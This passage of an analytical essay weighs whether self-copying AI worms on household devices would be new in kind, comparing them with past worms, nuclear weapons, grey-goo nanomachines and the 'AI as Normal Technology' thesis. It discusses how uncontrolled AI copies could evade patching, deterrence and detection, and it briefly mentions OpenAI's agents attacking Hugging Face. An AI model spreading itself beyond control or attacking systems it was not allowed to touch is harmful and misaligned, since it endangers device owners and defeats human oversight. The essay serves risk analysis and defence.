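Bailey and Anthropic recommend similar defences. Bailey suggests patches, good passwords and isolating devices from one another. Anthropic suggests quarantine by internet providers, and regulation like the British law that bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that nobody has a robust way to build safeguards into an open-weight model, because people can easily remove them. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the devices and networks.

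### Nuclear weapons

Worms multiply easily but have done limited harm. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive, but they don't copy themselves. Neutrons multiply inside an exploding bomb much as infections do, with each split atom releasing neutrons that can split others, but the process ends within about a millionth of a second as the core blows apart.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stockpile of nuclear warheads grew from a handful in 1945 to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. The Slammer worm infected a similar number of machines in minutes. Each warhead needed enriched uranium or plutonium, a factory and a government's order, so inspectors have had physical things to count and negotiators have been able to deal with the governments responsible. The stockpile is now about 12,000.

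Nuclear weapons were new in kind by two of the three tests. It is doubtful that they pass the mechanism test, because large fleets of ordinary bombers could already destroy cities, as they did in Tokyo in March 1945. But air defences that shoot down nine bombers in ten can save a city from conventional bombs but not from nuclear ones, so the old safeguard had failed. Past wars were also a poor guide to how bad a nuclear war could be. A technology can therefore be new in kind without copying itself, and worms show that copying alone doesn't make a technology catastrophic.

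The main replacement for air defence was deterrence, which works only if the attacker can be identified and has something to lose. Deterrence could still work against a company or state that used AI copies, but it would be much harder against a scattered population of copies that nobody controlled.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

Nanomachines that copy themselves are perhaps the closest parallel, because people feared them before anyone could build them. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be about 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they had enough raw material. This scenario became known as "grey goo" and was one of the dangers Bill Joy discussed in his 2000 essay.

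The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas replied the same year in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. He examined how physics would limit machines that eat living things. They would need energy and scarce chemical elements, and could travel only so fast, but the most revealing limit was heat. Freitas estimated that converting a kilogram of living matter would take about 100 megajoules, most of which would become waste heat. By his estimate, machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take around 20 months to consume all life on Earth. Faster machines would give off more heat, which would make them easier to detect early.

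Freitas showed that nanomachines could not be both fast and hard to notice, which would give people time to act if they were watching and had a defence ready. Drexler and Chris Phoenix later added, in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), that factories could make things at the molecular scale without free-roaming replicators, so a dangerous replicator would exist only if someone built it on purpose.

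Both answers are less reassuring for AI. Available compute limits the number of copies, and a data centre full of them uses a conspicuous amount of power. But if a hijacked television box draws five watts, two million of them draw only 10 megawatts, spread across homes around the world, where many of the boxes are switched on anyway. The traffic between the boxes is more likely to expose them than their heat is. Nobody needs a free-roaming nanomachine, but companies already have good commercial reasons to build AI systems that are easy to copy and can work without supervision.

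### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. By "normal" they mean that people can remain in control of AI and that its effects will probably take decades to unfold, because organisations adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

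Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's abilities from its power, meaning what it is in a position to do. They argue that even a very capable system can do little if people limit its access, monitor it and keep ways of shutting it down, all of which they can do without first solving the alignment problem. To prevent misuse, they would put most defences on the systems that attackers target, since a patched server resists an intruder whether it is a person or a model. They would also rather make society more resilient than try to keep powerful models out of circulation, which they expect to fail.

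The history of worms fits this view well. Nobody stopped people from writing worms, but software companies made them less effective. In 2004 Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default, and outbreaks like Slammer became rarer, though they did not end. Defenders did this without knowing who would write the next worm or why.

But slow adoption offers little protection here, because a worm can use a device without the approval that a hospital may take ten years to give an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that good defences do not depend on how fast attackers adopt AI, which is true where somebody maintains them. When Slammer spread, at least 75,000 machines still lacked a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

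They also expect people to trust AI systems with important work only after the systems have done well at less important work. The essay recommends better controls, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't refute it, but the attack does show that a leading developer did not yet have those controls.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of their claim in a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster change. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years. They also agreed that AI should not yet control critical systems. The case for treating AI as normal therefore depends partly on a forecast of how capable it will become and how soon.

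### The three tests applied to AI worms

An AI worm on household devices would probably fail the mechanism test. Worms have spread by themselves since 1988, and human programmers have adapted them to new devices. A large enough team could adapt them to every camera and television box on the market, so AI mainly makes the work cheaper.

The result of the defence test is less clear. A patch could end Slammer because Slammer could not change. Kimwolf could change only because people were running it, and the police could look for those people. An AI worm that carried its own model might adapt without anyone running it, although no published experiment has shown a worm that can do this reliably. If someone built one, arresting its author would achieve little, and each patch would close only one of its routes. Quarantine would still work because it cuts off the customer's connection regardless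 of what is running on the device, but it would need to be faster and more widespread, and somebody would have to pay for it.

The past is a reasonable guide to what a botnet of television boxes could do as long as its models are weak. It could flood websites, steal passwords and help criminals hide their traffic, as botnets do now. But the harm that past worms did depended partly on what their creators wanted. Slammer reached tens of thousands of machines but had no instructions to damage them, and Moore and colleagues thought that a malicious version would probably have been far worse. Past worms therefore don't show how much harm even an ordinary worm could do, and they are a poorer guide still to one that could choose its own targets. Freitas calculated a limit on the harm from nanomachines, but nobody has yet done so for such a worm.
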